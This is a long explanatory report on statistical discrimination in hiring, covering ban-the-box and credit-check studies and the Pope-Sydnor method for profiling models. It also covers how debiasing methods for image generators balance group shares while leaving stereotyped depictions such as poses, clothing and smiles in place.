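### Hiding a criminal record

Some policies hide a fact about the individual but leave the group visible. They can have the opposite effect from hiding the group, because an employer who knows less about each applicant has more reason to use group averages. In Phelps's formula, hiding a useful signal lowers *γ*.

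"Ban the box" laws are the main example. They stop American employers from asking about criminal convictions (the "box") on job application forms, although employers can still check later, for instance after a first interview or a conditional job offer. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with records get an interview. Because black men are more likely to have a record, many also expected the laws to narrow the racial gap in employment.

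Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's law took effect in 2015. The jobs were mostly entry-level ones in restaurants and shops. The applications went out in pairs, one with a distinctly black name and one with a distinctly white name, and the researchers decided at random which applicants had a felony conviction. Agan (2018) gives the share of applicants who got a positive response, known as the callback rate, at employers that had to remove the question:

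| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law, with a record | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Before the law, without a record | 13.4% | 14.1% |
| After the law, record hidden | 10.3% | 14.8% |

Before the law, a criminal record made a large difference and race made a small one. Afterwards, black applicants without records did worse, and white applicants with records did much better.

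Most employers in the study had never asked about criminal records, so the law didn't change their forms. Agan and Starr used these employers as a comparison to account for other reasons the racial gap might have grown, such as the time of year. The working paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), reported that the white advantage in callbacks grew by 3.2 percentage points at employers that removed the question and shrank by 0.5 points at the others. The difference of 3.7 points is their simplest estimate of the law's effect. In the published version, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the law and 43% more after it.

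We can also use these numbers to estimate roughly what employers assumed. If hiding records leads to a callback rate between the two earlier rates, the 10.3% rate for black applicants implies that employers thought 57% of them had a record. The rate for white applicants is higher than the earlier rate for those without records, as if employers assumed that none of them had one. The true difference between the groups is much smaller. Using a national survey, Agan and Starr calculated that 29.4% of black men and 24.7% of white men without a college degree had a conviction between the ages of 18 and 25.

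Some applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school in the usual way. In the same survey, 43% of young men with a GED had a conviction, compared with 18% of those with a high school diploma. An employer who was only trying to avoid people with records should have paid more attention to the GED than to race, but a GED had no significant effect on callbacks before or after the law. Agan and Starr conclude that employers were relying on "exaggerated impressions" of racial differences in convictions, which makes this inaccurate statistical discrimination.

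Dislike could still explain part of the result. Suppose that some employers reject applicants who have a record and also reject black applicants for reasons unrelated to crime. When the law hides records, these employers start calling white applicants with records, but black applicants gain nothing. The racial gap grows even though the employers have no beliefs about which black applicants are criminals. Agan and Starr think this probably contributes. But it doesn't explain why black applicants without records lost callbacks, which would happen if employers were guessing about records.

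### From callbacks to jobs

Fictitious applicants can't accept a job, so the experiment doesn't show whether the laws changed employment. *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) compares places that adopted these laws at different times, using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a large monthly survey of American households. For black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the laws reduced the chance of having a job by 3.4 percentage points. The estimated drop for similar Hispanic men was 2.3 points, but the evidence for it was weaker.

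Doleac and Hansen interpret this as statistical discrimination because older black men without degrees became more likely to have a job. Employers trying to avoid recent offenders would have had a reason to replace younger black men with older ones, but employers who disliked black workers would not. This is a sensible test, though it can't rule out a dislike of young black men in particular.

Later work has made the employment result much less certain. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected mistakes in the list of which places had which laws. The estimates from the Current Population Survey barely changed, but those from the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample, were no longer statistically significant. The estimates from the two surveys now differ by more than chance would explain.

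Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the study period to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They estimated that the laws lowered young black men's employment by three to four percentage points up to 2014, much as Doleac and Hansen had found, but raised it by about two points after that, with no significant effect overall. The early fall came mainly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. Those jobs are too small a share of all jobs for such a large effect to be plausible, so Kaestner and Wang suspect that it may be spurious.

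The callback experiment is the stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled what each employer saw. It shows that hiding records made employers rely more on race when deciding whom to call. It is unclear whether this reduced employment among black men. Employers can still reject someone after a later check, and Kaestner and Wang point out that the laws are hard to enforce. Black men with records may also have gained some of the jobs that those without records lost.

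Many of these laws also limit how employers can use a criminal record. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, distinguish a "screening ban", which delays the question, from a "use prohibition", which prevents an employer from withdrawing a conditional offer unless the record is relevant to the job. A use prohibition applies when employers already have the record, so they don't have to guess at it.

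### Credit checks and noisy interviews

Some American employers check applicants' credit reports. *Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that banning these checks reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points, even though Black Americans have poorer credit on average. Black workers who were hired also became 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily, which suggests that employers were choosing less well.

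Bartik and Nelson argue that the effect of removing a signal depends on how precise it is compared with the other signals, and not necessarily on which group has the better average. They estimate that interviews and other ways of judging applicants are less informative about black applicants, which makes a credit report more valuable to those applicants.

An invented example shows how this works. Both groups have an average ability of 60. An interview has a *γ* of 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and a credit report would have a *γ* of 0.5 for either group if it were the only signal. An employer who has both signals gives them a combined weight of 0.83 for group A and 0.67 for group B. These are the estimates for applicants who score 80 on everything the employer sees:

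| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview and credit report | 76.7 | 73.3 | 3.3 |
| Interview only | 76.0 | 70.0 | 6.0 |

Without the credit report, the strong applicant from group A loses less than a point, while the one from group B loses more than three. Weak applicants from group B gain, because the employer has less evidence against them. The ban therefore hurts group B when employers hire only the best applicants.

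Employers may also look for a replacement signal. *No More Credit Score* (Shoag, 2016) reports that employers asked for more education and experience after bans on employer credit checks. Employment rose in the areas with the lowest credit scores, but black workers and people under 22 did relatively worse.

Adding a signal can have the opposite effect. Doleac and Hansen cite a study by Abigail Wozniak which found that black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, probably because the tests let people who didn't use drugs prove it. They also cite David Autor and David Scarborough's study of a national firm that introduced a personality test on which black applicants scored lower. The test didn't change the racial mix of the firm's hires, which suggests that its managers had already assumed a difference of about that size.

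### Taking the group out of the proxies

Companies often use statistical models to set prices or determine eligibility. Leaving the group out of a model doesn't stop it from using proxies, because fitting gives weight to anything that improves its predictions. Companies can also leave out the proxies, but many proxies contain useful information about the individual. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a way to keep that information and remove only the part of a proxy's predictive power that comes from its link to the group.

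Suppose an employer's model predicts ability from an applicant's test score and whether they took an evening course. Among people in the same group with the same score, those who took the course are 1 point more able. Among people with the same score and the same course status, those in group A are 4 points more able than those in group B. The course is a strong proxy for group, because 90% of group A took it and only 10% of group B did.

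A model fitted without the group label will assign 4.2 points to the course. Only 1 of those points reflects a real difference between people who took it and people who didn't. The other 3.2 are there because applicants who took the course are more likely to belong to group A.

Pope and Sydnor's method has two steps. The company first fits the model with the group included, which gives the correct weights of 1 point for the course and 4 for the group. When it makes predictions, it then gives everyone the same average value for the group. In this example the groups are equal in size, so everyone gets 2 of the 4 points. These are the estimates for applicants who score 70:

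| | Took the course | Didn't take it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted without the group | 66.6 | 62.4 | 4.2 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 65.0 | 64.0 | 1.0 |
| Group and course both left out | 64.5 | 64.5 | 0 |

The third model treats the two applicants alike but ignores a real difference between them. Pope and Sydnor's method keeps that difference without rewarding anyone for seeming to belong to group A. Awkwardly, the company must record people's groups to remove their influence. Without this information, it can't separate the 1 point from the 3.2.

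The method also doesn't make the groups' average estimates equal. Far more people in group A took the course, so among applicants with the same score, group A's average estimate is still 0.8 points higher. That may be fair if everyone had the same chance to take the course, but less so if the college turned away people from group B.

### Discrimination by someone else

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, provide a way to measure such cases by dividing total discrimination, the gap in treatment between equally qualified people from different groups, into direct and systemic discrimination. Direct discrimination is the effect of a person's group on a decision when everything else the decision-maker sees is the same. Systemic discrimination comes from differences in those other things, which may result from unfair decisions elsewhere.

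An earlier version of the paper by Bohren, Hull and Imas gives the example of criminal records. Suppose two groups of 100 people are equally qualified and law-abiding, but the police stop group B more often, so 10 people in group A and 30 in group B have a record. An employer that ignores group and hires everyone without a record will hire 90 people from group A and 70 from group B. The gap of 20 is entirely systemic. If the employer also rejects a tenth of the people in group B who have no record, it hires only 63 of them. The total gap is then 27, of which 7 is direct.

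Researchers who send employers identical résumés can detect only direct discrimination, because both applicants have the same record. To capture more, Bohren, Hull and Imas designed an "iterated audit", which follows applicants through several rounds of hiring, so that discrimination in an early round can affect the experience they bring to a later one. In one of their field experiments, racial discrimination accumulated from round to round. They also show that systemic discrimination can arise because one group has fewer chances to develop skills or because the available signals are less informative about it, as with the noisy interviews.

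In the example, hiding the group perfectly would get jobs for the 7 people whom the employer rejected for belonging to group B, but not for the other 20. Hiding the records would help those 20, provided the employer didn't use group membership to guess who had a record. In Agan and Starr's experiment, employers did guess this way, so a policy aimed at systemic discrimination increased direct discrimination.

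## What does debiasing an image generator change?

Most methods for debiasing image generators choose a person's group, often by adding a word such as "female" to the prompt, and leave the generator to fill in the rest of the picture. This can produce equal numbers of women and men without changing how the generator depicts either. Anonymous résumés do nearly the opposite, because they hide an applicant's group from the employer.

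### Group shares and depictions

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, separate the number of people in each group from the way they look. In slightly simpler symbols, their formula is

p(*x* | prompt) = Σ p(*a* | prompt) × p(*x* | prompt, *a*)

Here *x* is a picture, *a* is a protected attribute such as gender, and Σ means adding up the results for every value of *a*. This formula extends the earlier one for gender and pose to everything in the picture. The term p(*a* | prompt) gives the group shares, such as 90% men for "a photo of a chief executive". The depiction, p(*x* | prompt, *a*), is how likely each picture is when the person belongs to a given group.

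The formula treats the model as first picking a group at random and then making a picture of someone from that group. A diffusion model doesn't work in this order, since the person and the setting emerge together from the same noise, but the arithmetic still holds as long as each picture shows one person from one of the listed groups.

Balancing an image generator sets each group's share of the images to a target, but it can do this without changing how each group is depicted. Suppose 90% of the executives a generator depicts are men, and 80% of the men but only 40% of the women have a commanding pose. A developer could make the shares of men and women equal and leave those pose rates the same.

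| Per 100 pictures | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Men in a commanding pose | 72 | 40 |
| Men in another pose | 18 | 10 |
| Women in a commanding pose | 4 | 20 |
| Women in another pose | 6 | 30 |
| Chance that a commanding figure is a man | 95% | 67% |
| Chance that any other figure is a man | 75% | 25% |

Someone who sees only a commanding pose and guesses that the person is a man would be right 95% of the time before balancing (72 out of 76) and 67% of the time after it (40 out of 60). Balancing makes the pose weaker evidence, but the pose is still informative, because without it the guess would be right 50% of the time.

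The fall from 95% to 67% comes entirely from the larger number of women. Men have the pose twice as often as women, so seeing it doubles the odds of a man both before balancing (from 9 to 1 up to 18 to 1) and after (from even odds to 2 to 1). In one way the pose matters more after balancing, because the best guess now depends on it and is right 70% of the time. Before balancing, the best guess was a man whatever the pose.

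Balancing also changes how executives look as a group. The number with a commanding pose falls from 76 to 60 out of 100 because more of them are women. To break the link between gender and pose, the developer would have to change how men and women are depicted, for instance by giving both the commanding pose 60% of the time.

Most of the scores that researchers use to test debiasing depend only on the group shares. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, use

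fairness = 1 − Σ |*p* − 1/*k*| ÷ (2 × (1 − 1/*k*))

where *k* is the number of groups and *p* is each group's share. With 90% men and 10% women, each share is 0.4 away from one half, and the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With equal shares it is 1, the maximum. The executives would therefore go from 0.2 to a perfect score with no change in how often each gender has a commanding pose.

### Setting the target

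A balancing method needs a target, and someone has to choose it. Sakurai and Sato offer a range of targets between the real workforce and equal shares. When they start from employment statistics, their formula simplifies to

target share ∝ (workforce share)^(1/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If 90% of real executives are men, a temperature of 1 reproduces the 90%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each share, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1 and gives 75% men. As the temperature rises further, the shares approach 50% each.

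They point out that workforce figures may themselves result from discrimination or unequal access to education, so matching them isn't necessarily fair. They used equal shares in their own experiments. Either choice determines only how many people from each group appear.

### Adding words to the prompt

The simplest way to balance the groups shown in images is to pick a group at random, in the target proportions, and write it into the prompt. Fair Diffusion, an early method, uses a look-up table to recognise prompts with a known bias. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) explains that the method then adds the group, at a chosen strength, to the numbers that represent the prompt, so the prompt needs no new words. PreciseDebias uses a language model to rewrite the prompt itself, so that the groups it names follow a chosen distribution.

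A table covers only the prompts and groups that its makers thought of. FairT2I instead asks a language model which attributes, such as gender, race or age, a generator is likely to fill in for a given prompt, and what values each could take. FairT2I then picks a value at random and adds it to the end of the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

Sakurai and Sato tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with 210 portraits per occupation for each version of the method. They compared each portrait with 1,620 reference pictures of people whose ethnicity and gender they had specified, and gave it the most common label among the seven closest matches. Before debiasing, 85.7% of the chief executives matched white men. When the language model GPT-4o supplied the attributes, no label accounted for more than 13.8%. The change is large, although the 13.8% figure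 slightly overstates it because "Caucasian man" and "White man" were separate labels that together made up 24.3%.

The effect of debiasing on images of nurses depends heavily on the language model. With DeepSeek-V3 in place of GPT-4o, at least 94% of the nurses matched labels for women both before and after debiasing. The racial mix changed but didn't become more varied, as the most common label went from "Caucasian woman" at 39% to "Multiracial woman" at 49%. Sakurai and Sato describe the result as overcorrection, but the gender imbalance seems not to have been corrected at all. DeepSeek-V3 gave "female" as the only possible gender for 14 of the 131 occupations in their list, and if nursing was one of them, the method could not have added men.

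Adding a group to the prompt also turns a neutral prompt into an explicit one. The women a generator produces when asked for a woman may differ from the few it produced when the prompt didn't specify gender, so the depiction can shift in either direction, and the method doesn't control which. Twenty human judges rated pictures of various occupations as much more diverse after debiasing with GPT-4o (3.9 out of 5, up from 2.8) and slightly less faithful to the prompt (3.8, down from 4.1). Those ratings don't show whether the men and women had similar poses or settings.

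### Editing embeddings and weights

Some methods leave the prompt's wording unchanged and alter its embedding, the list of numbers that the text encoder makes from the prompt. ITI-GEN uses reference photographs to learn an extra piece of embedding for each group, then attaches it to the prompt's embedding. The ITI-GEN paper argues that pictures can specify some attributes better than words, which seems plausible for attributes like skin tone.

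Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, calculate a direction for each group by subtraction. To find the direction for "female", they take the embedding of a prompt about a female doctor, subtract that of the same prompt without "female", and average the differences over ten occupations. They store fourteen such directions, for two genders, four races and the eight combinations. When a user enters a neutral prompt, the method picks a direction at random and computes

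new embedding = prompt embedding + *α* × group direction

where *α* (alpha) sets the strength. In their tests, carpenters changed from men to women at an *α* of about 0.75, while nurses changed from women to men only at about 1.5. Above 3, the pictures became much less recognisable as the occupation in the prompt.

Their stated aim is to change the person and keep the background, layout and style. A method that did this perfectly would balance the genders and also remove the link between gender and pose. Suppose it took the original executives, 76% of whom had a commanding pose, and assigned each one a gender at random without changing the pose. About 76% of the men and 76% of the women would then have that pose. This would work like a randomised experiment, where chance alone decides who gets which treatment.

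This may not happen in practice. The direction for "female" comes from the text encoder's response to that word, so it may include clothing or settings that the encoder associates with women. Sambandham and Schön found that the group directions overlap and that even "male" and "female" point partly the same way, perhaps because both words suggest a human subject. They measured how well the method preserved the prompt by asking other AI models whether the person in the image was, for example, a carpenter. A woman holding a clipboard on a building site might pass that test as easily as a man using a saw.

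Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in the layers that combine the text with the developing picture. Korada and colleagues explain that UCE adjusts how strongly a word such as "nurse" pulls the picture towards each group, in a ratio the developer specifies. After this one edit, the model needs no added words or vectors. But UCE can balance only attributes that were listed in advance.

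### Retraining on outcomes or examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training to change its behaviour. Shen and colleagues, whose method Korada and colleagues summarise, add a penalty that grows as the mix of people in the generated pictures moves away from a target mix. If a batch of ten executives has nine men and the target is five, training has to turn about four of the men into women. This penalty does not push the model to change a woman's pose, because a woman with a notepad and a woman behind the desk count equally towards the target.

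A developer can also fine-tune the model on pictures in which groups are more evenly represented. This can change how the model depicts each group, because each picture shows a whole scene. If the new pictures include many women in charge of meetings, the model may also learn to depict women in that role. If they show equal numbers of men in suits and women with notepads, the training data will contain the stereotype more often than before. The result depends on who chose the pictures and whether they checked how each group was depicted as well as how often it appeared.

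Both kinds of fine-tuning require access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power. Fu and colleagues note that methods that change only the prompt also work on closed commercial products, where outsiders can't change anything else.

### Steering a picture as it forms

A diffusion model generates an image over many steps, so a program can check the unfinished image and adjust the remaining steps. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) describes Text Embedding Steering, which does this by revising the prompt's embedding during generation.

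The program assigns each picture a group so that the whole set will match the target shares. During a chosen range of steps, it subtracts the predicted noise to estimate what the finished picture will look like. It compares this estimate with descriptions such as "a male person" and "a female person" using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. If the assigned group is female, the program changes the embedding to improve the match with "a female person", while limiting both the size of the change and any loss of match with the original prompt. The generator continues with the new embedding, and the program checks again.

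Early corrections changed the whole picture, while late ones mostly affected local details. This fits Yamamoto and colleagues' finding that layout can be read from a model's internal state before clothing can.

Kim and colleagues made 600 pictures of people in six occupations with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and repeated this five times. Their measure of imbalance between men and women fell from 0.85 to 0.26. They also measured picture quality and how well the pictures matched the prompt, but not whether men and women differed in dress or pose. This gap matters because a picture can match "a female person" better by including whatever CLIP associates with women. Long hair or make-up might raise the match score, and the method would then strengthen those cues while balancing the groups.

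DiffLens changes the generator's internal features instead of the prompt. It identifies the features associated with a group and strengthens or weakens them while the image forms.

Korada and colleagues developed SelfDebias, which, unlike all of these methods, doesn't need anyone to name the groups. It generates 2,000 pictures for a prompt and sorts them by similarity into clusters, without labels. It then steers new batches so that the clusters appear in more equal numbers, giving broad clusters more weight than their subdivisions.

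How equalising clusters affects a stereotype depends on which clusters the method finds. If the clusters for "chief executive" are men behind desks and women with notepads, equalising them gives equal numbers of men and women but keeps the stereotype. If the method instead finds four clusters, with both genders in both positions, equalising them removes the link between gender and position. Korada and colleagues found that faces separated well by gender, while race and age were harder to separate. Their main measure of success was again how close the groups came to equal shares.

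### Removing group information

Attribute suppression tries to remove information about the group, while balancing adds or redirects it. Suppression is much more like an anonymous résumé than balancing is, but most debiasing methods for image generators don't use it.

FairImagen suppresses the part of a prompt's embedding that carries information about groups, such as gender. If an embedding of "chief executive" had only two numbers, 3 for seniority and 2 for how far the phrase leans towards men, suppression would keep the 3 and set the 2 to zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single one stands for gender. Fu and colleagues therefore start with short prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and calculate how the average embeddings of the groups differ. They then look for a smaller set of directions that keeps as much of the prompts' content as possible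 but little of that difference. A setting controls how much content they are willing to lose. The program applies the resulting transformation to every new prompt's embedding before generation starts.

The trade-off exists because seniority and gender may not be separate in the embedding. If the embedding of "senior" already leans towards men, removing that lean also removes some of the word's meaning. Fu and colleagues criticise an earlier suppression method, TBIE, for suppressing so much that pictures lost important parts of the prompt. Their own method targets differences between group averages, so more complicated patterns can survive, much as Gonen and Goldberg found that debiased words kept their old neighbours.

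Even perfect suppression wouldn't guarantee equal numbers of men and women. The generator still has to depict someone, and if the prompt doesn't lean towards either gender, the outcome depends on the generator's defaults. These can be extreme. Balestri's results for "a human being" were almost entirely male.

Suppression can also produce people who look like a blend of the groups, such as a man who appears feminine, an example Fu and colleagues give. To avoid this, they add back some of the group direction, in random amounts taken from real prompts about each group. FairImagen therefore replaces the prompt's original lean toward one group with a random one, which makes it partly a balancing method.

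Explicit prompts are also a problem, because a program that removes gender from "a photo of a female chief executive" removes something the user asked for. A developer can exempt such prompts, but then any stereotypes they bring out will remain.

Negative prompts are a cruder tool that many users already have. At each step, a typical diffusion model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference. At a strength of 7, the setting that Fu and colleagues used, the calculation is

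7 × (prediction with the prompt) − 6 × (prediction without it)

A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the second prediction with something the user doesn't want, such as "man". The picture then moves away from whatever the model associates with that word. For a portrait, this usually produces a woman rather than someone without a gender, so a user who adds the negative prompt to half of the prompts is balancing indirectly. It may also make dark suits and large desks less likely, if the model associates those with men.

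### What OpenAI and Google disclose

Companies that sell image generators publish much less detail about their methods than researchers do. The fullest recent account is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested both generators with neutral prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", and for groups, such as three construction workers.

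| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in prompts for one person | 86% | 79% |
| White people, in prompts for one person | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts for one person that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Men, in prompts for a group | 61% | 56% |

The improvement was much larger for race than for gender. More than half of the prompts asking for one person still produced the same gender all 20 times. The measure is also lenient, because a prompt that produced 19 men and one woman would count as varied. All of these numbers describe group shares, and OpenAI reported nothing about the poses, clothes or roles of the people pictured.

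OpenAI said it planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, a form of fine-tuning. It didn't set a target, and wrote that it saw no single "correct" balance in its data. Its long-term goal was for neutral prompts to give results suited to the user's location. It also tested whether the model added variety where it shouldn't, for instance by changing the race of America's founding fathers. The new model gave the expected people 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

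OpenAI's more recent documents don't report comparable figures. Neither its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, has a section on demographic representation. Both focus on how well the company blocks harmful pictures, such as sexual or violent ones. OpenAI may have kept, changed or dropped the measures it described in 2025.

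Google's documents are similarly brief. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* says that specialist teams independent of the developers evaluated the model for representation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) list general precautions, including filtering the training data, fine-tuning and safety filters. Neither names a measure that deals with the mix of people in the pictures, though both refer readers to the cards for the underlying Gemini models.

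Companies disclose so little that outsiders have to infer what the products do from the pictures. In April 2026, Mind the Product asked ChatGPT for a doctor and got a white man in his early 50s at a desk in a private office. When it asked for a nurse, it got a white woman about twenty years younger in a hospital corridor. This is only one picture of each, but the two people differ in age and setting as well as gender. If OpenAI balanced only gender, half of the doctors would be women, but ChatGPT could still show doctors as older people in offices and nurses as younger people in corridors.

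## Which stereotyped cues stay in the pictures once the groups are balanced?

Balancing can leave the depiction of each group unchanged, so clothes, smiles and settings that separated men from women beforehand may still separate them afterwards. Researchers have measured many of these cues, but mostly in models without debiasing. Few have debiased a model and measured the cues again, which is necessary to find out which ones remain.

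### Clothes, objects and smiles

A simple way to find cues is to change only the gender word in a prompt. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) took about 73,000 neutral sentences, such as "a person playing an instrument", and made a masculine and a feminine version of each. They gave all three versions the same starting noise, so any difference between the pictures came from the gender word. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, and used a program to list the objects in each picture.

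In the preprint *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), objects named in the prompt appeared in similar patterns for men and women, while objects the prompt didn't mention differed. Changing "man" to "woman" could change which instrument the person played, and sometimes the layout of the whole scene. The preprint scores objects from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine). Bow ties, fedoras and suspenders scored 1, while veils, bikinis and shawls scored between 0 and 0.02.

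These differences are statistically significant, but with so many pictures even a tiny difference would be. The clothing scores are more informative because they are so extreme. Wu and colleagues also point out that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. They suggest that associating women with dresses may be harmless, while associating them with kitchens might not be.

Nobody had debiased these three models, but the result applies almost directly to the simplest kind of balancing. A developer who adds "man" to half of the prompts and "woman" to the other half will get pictures much like these, including the bow ties and shawls. The result is weaker evidence about methods that change the model's weights or steer the picture during generation.

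Facial expressions differ too. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) inspected 602 pictures of people in various occupations that they had made in spring 2024 with two commercial generators, DALL-E 3 and Ideogram. Ideogram's pictures were nearly balanced, with 153 women and 138 men, but 74.5% of the women were smiling, compared with 33.3% of the men. Guessing that everyone smiling was a woman and everyone else a man would be correct 71% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing a woman. DALL-E 3's pictures showed a similar gap, though they included only 39 women.

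Part of this gap may come from the occupations. If Ideogram puts most of its women in caring jobs and everyone in those jobs smiles, women will smile more overall even if the generator depicts men and women in the same job the same way. Comparing people within one job would settle this, but four pictures per job from each generator are too few. DALL-E 3's dental therapists do fit the stereotype, since the one woman is beaming and the three men have neutral expressions. Leppälampi and colleagues found no difference in where men and women directed their gaze.

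Generated pictures may also contain cues that are weaker or absent in real photographs. *BiasConnect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion with internet photographs of computer programmers, 48 of men and 48 of women. Gender mainly affected body type in the photographs, but in the generated pictures it also affected facial expression. The sample is small and covers only one occupation, but it suggests that the model doesn't simply copy differences found in photographs.

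People also use some of these cues to count the men and women in the pictures. For *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers independently classified by gender the people in generated pictures of groups, such as geologists. They agreed very often, which they attributed mainly to how stereotyped the people looked. DALL-E gave women skirts, long hair and high heels, and men beards and suits.

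### Skin tone

Skin tone is the most studied cue for race, and it can vary within a group as well as between groups. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan measured it in generated images for 93 stigmatized identities, or traits that people tend to look down on. These include illnesses, disabilities, drug use, poverty and several ethnic groups. A typical prompt was for a front-facing photo, in daylight, of a person who has psoriasis.

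Three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1 and XL) each generated 50 pictures per prompt. A program found the skin in each picture and measured how light, red and yellow it was. In pictures from XL, the newest version, skin was 13.5% darker and 23.8% less red than in those from the earlier two.

Wilson and colleagues interpret this as a stronger association between stigma and people of colour, but acknowledge that earlier models showed too many light-skinned people, so darker skin is partly a correction. Whether the darker skin is a stereotype depends on how much darker XL makes people with stigmatized identities than people without them.

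The loss of variety in skin tone is harder to defend. Skin tones varied about 30% less in XL than in the earlier versions, and they varied less for at least 60% of the stigmatized identities than for people whose prompt mentioned no stigma. They were more uniform for racial and ethnic groups than for the other identities. A developer who balanced race by adding group names to XL's prompts could therefore get the right number of people from each group but give nearly everyone in a group the same skin tone.

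This comparison covers ordinary releases of a model, not one model before and after debiasing. XL is larger than its predecessors and its developers trained it differently, so the study can't show what caused the change.

### Chores, hobbies and paid work

In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 neutral prompts about not only jobs but also everyday activities, places and objects, such as "a person who is mowing the lawn". They made 200 pictures per prompt with each of five models, two Flux models and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. They then used another AI model to label each person's apparent gender, showing it only the part of the picture that contained the person so that the background wouldn't influence the label.

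The table gives the share of pictures that showed women, averaged across the five models.

| What the prompt described | Women |
|---|---|
| Looking after a baby | 88% |
| Shopping | 83% |
| A person with jewellery | 77% |
| Doing laundry | 68% |
| Washing dishes | 66% |
| Vacuuming and other cleaning | 56% |
| Having a job interview | 41% |
| Ordinary work | 34% |
| Making or worrying about money | 24% |
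| A person with a metal object | 21% |
| Playing computer games | 9% |
| Maintaining a car | 8% |
| Working on the outside of a house | 5% |

The models produced more men than women overall, so 68% women for laundry is a bigger departure from their usual output than it seems. Some of the pattern reflects real life, since surveys find that women do more of the laundry and men more of the mowing. But Girrbach and colleagues cite research that computer gamers are male much less often than people think. Objects were weaker cues than occupations. For most objects the share of women was around 40%, while prompts for nursing jobs produced 96% women and prompts for installation jobs almost none.

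These figures measure how often each gender appears when the prompt names an activity. They don't show what a woman is likely to be doing when the prompt names only her gender, and Girrbach and colleagues say they didn't study prompts that make gender explicit. A developer could in principle balance every one of these activities, but a method like Fair Diffusion, which relies on a table of known biases, will miss laundry and car maintenance unless someone has listed them.

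Girrbach and colleagues also discarded pictures that showed both a man and a woman, because they needed one gender label per picture. They therefore can't tell whether the man or the woman washes the dishes when a picture shows both in a kitchen.

### A chief executive and an assistant

Wan and Chang asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of two people, one on the left and one on the right, such as a chief executive and an assistant. They paired each of 20 stereotypically male jobs with each of 20 stereotypically female jobs, in both orders, which made 800 prompts. They also requested three single portraits for each job. Human annotators judged whether each person looked masculine or feminine.

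The stereotype score is the percentage of people who fit the stereotype for their job minus the percentage who go against it. It rose from 10 for single portraits to 47 for pairs.

| | One person per picture | Two people per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Men in stereotypically male jobs | 35% | 75% |
| Men in stereotypically female jobs | 25% | 28% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 10 | 47 |
| Men in all jobs | 30% | 51% |

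In the pairs, men had most of the stereotypically male jobs and women had most of the other jobs. An auditor who only counted men and women would find almost perfect balance, because 51% of the people were men.

Wan and Chang also tested rank within a single line of work, for example by requesting an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. The difference in the share of men between senior and junior roles rose from 5 percentage points in single portraits to 19 in pairs, where men held 60% of the senior roles and 41% of the junior ones. This effect is much smaller than the one for occupations.

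DALL-E 3 probably counts as a debiased system. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) describes how DALL-E rewrote prompts to add details about the person. When the researchers asked for a doctor and told it not to modify the prompt, it still expanded the request into a description of a Middle Eastern man in his 40s. If this rewriting worked better for one person than for two, it could explain Wan and Chang's result. But outsiders can't switch the rewriting off, so they can't compare DALL-E 3 with and without it.

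The single portraits are also an unreliable baseline. Only about 30% of them showed men, compared with 86% in OpenAI's tests of DALL-E 3 and 87% in Leppälampi and colleagues' pictures. The prompts and dates differed, and Wan and Chang had only 120 single portraits of occupations. Their comparison of single portraits with pairs may therefore exaggerate the change. The 47-point gap within the pairs doesn't depend on that comparison.

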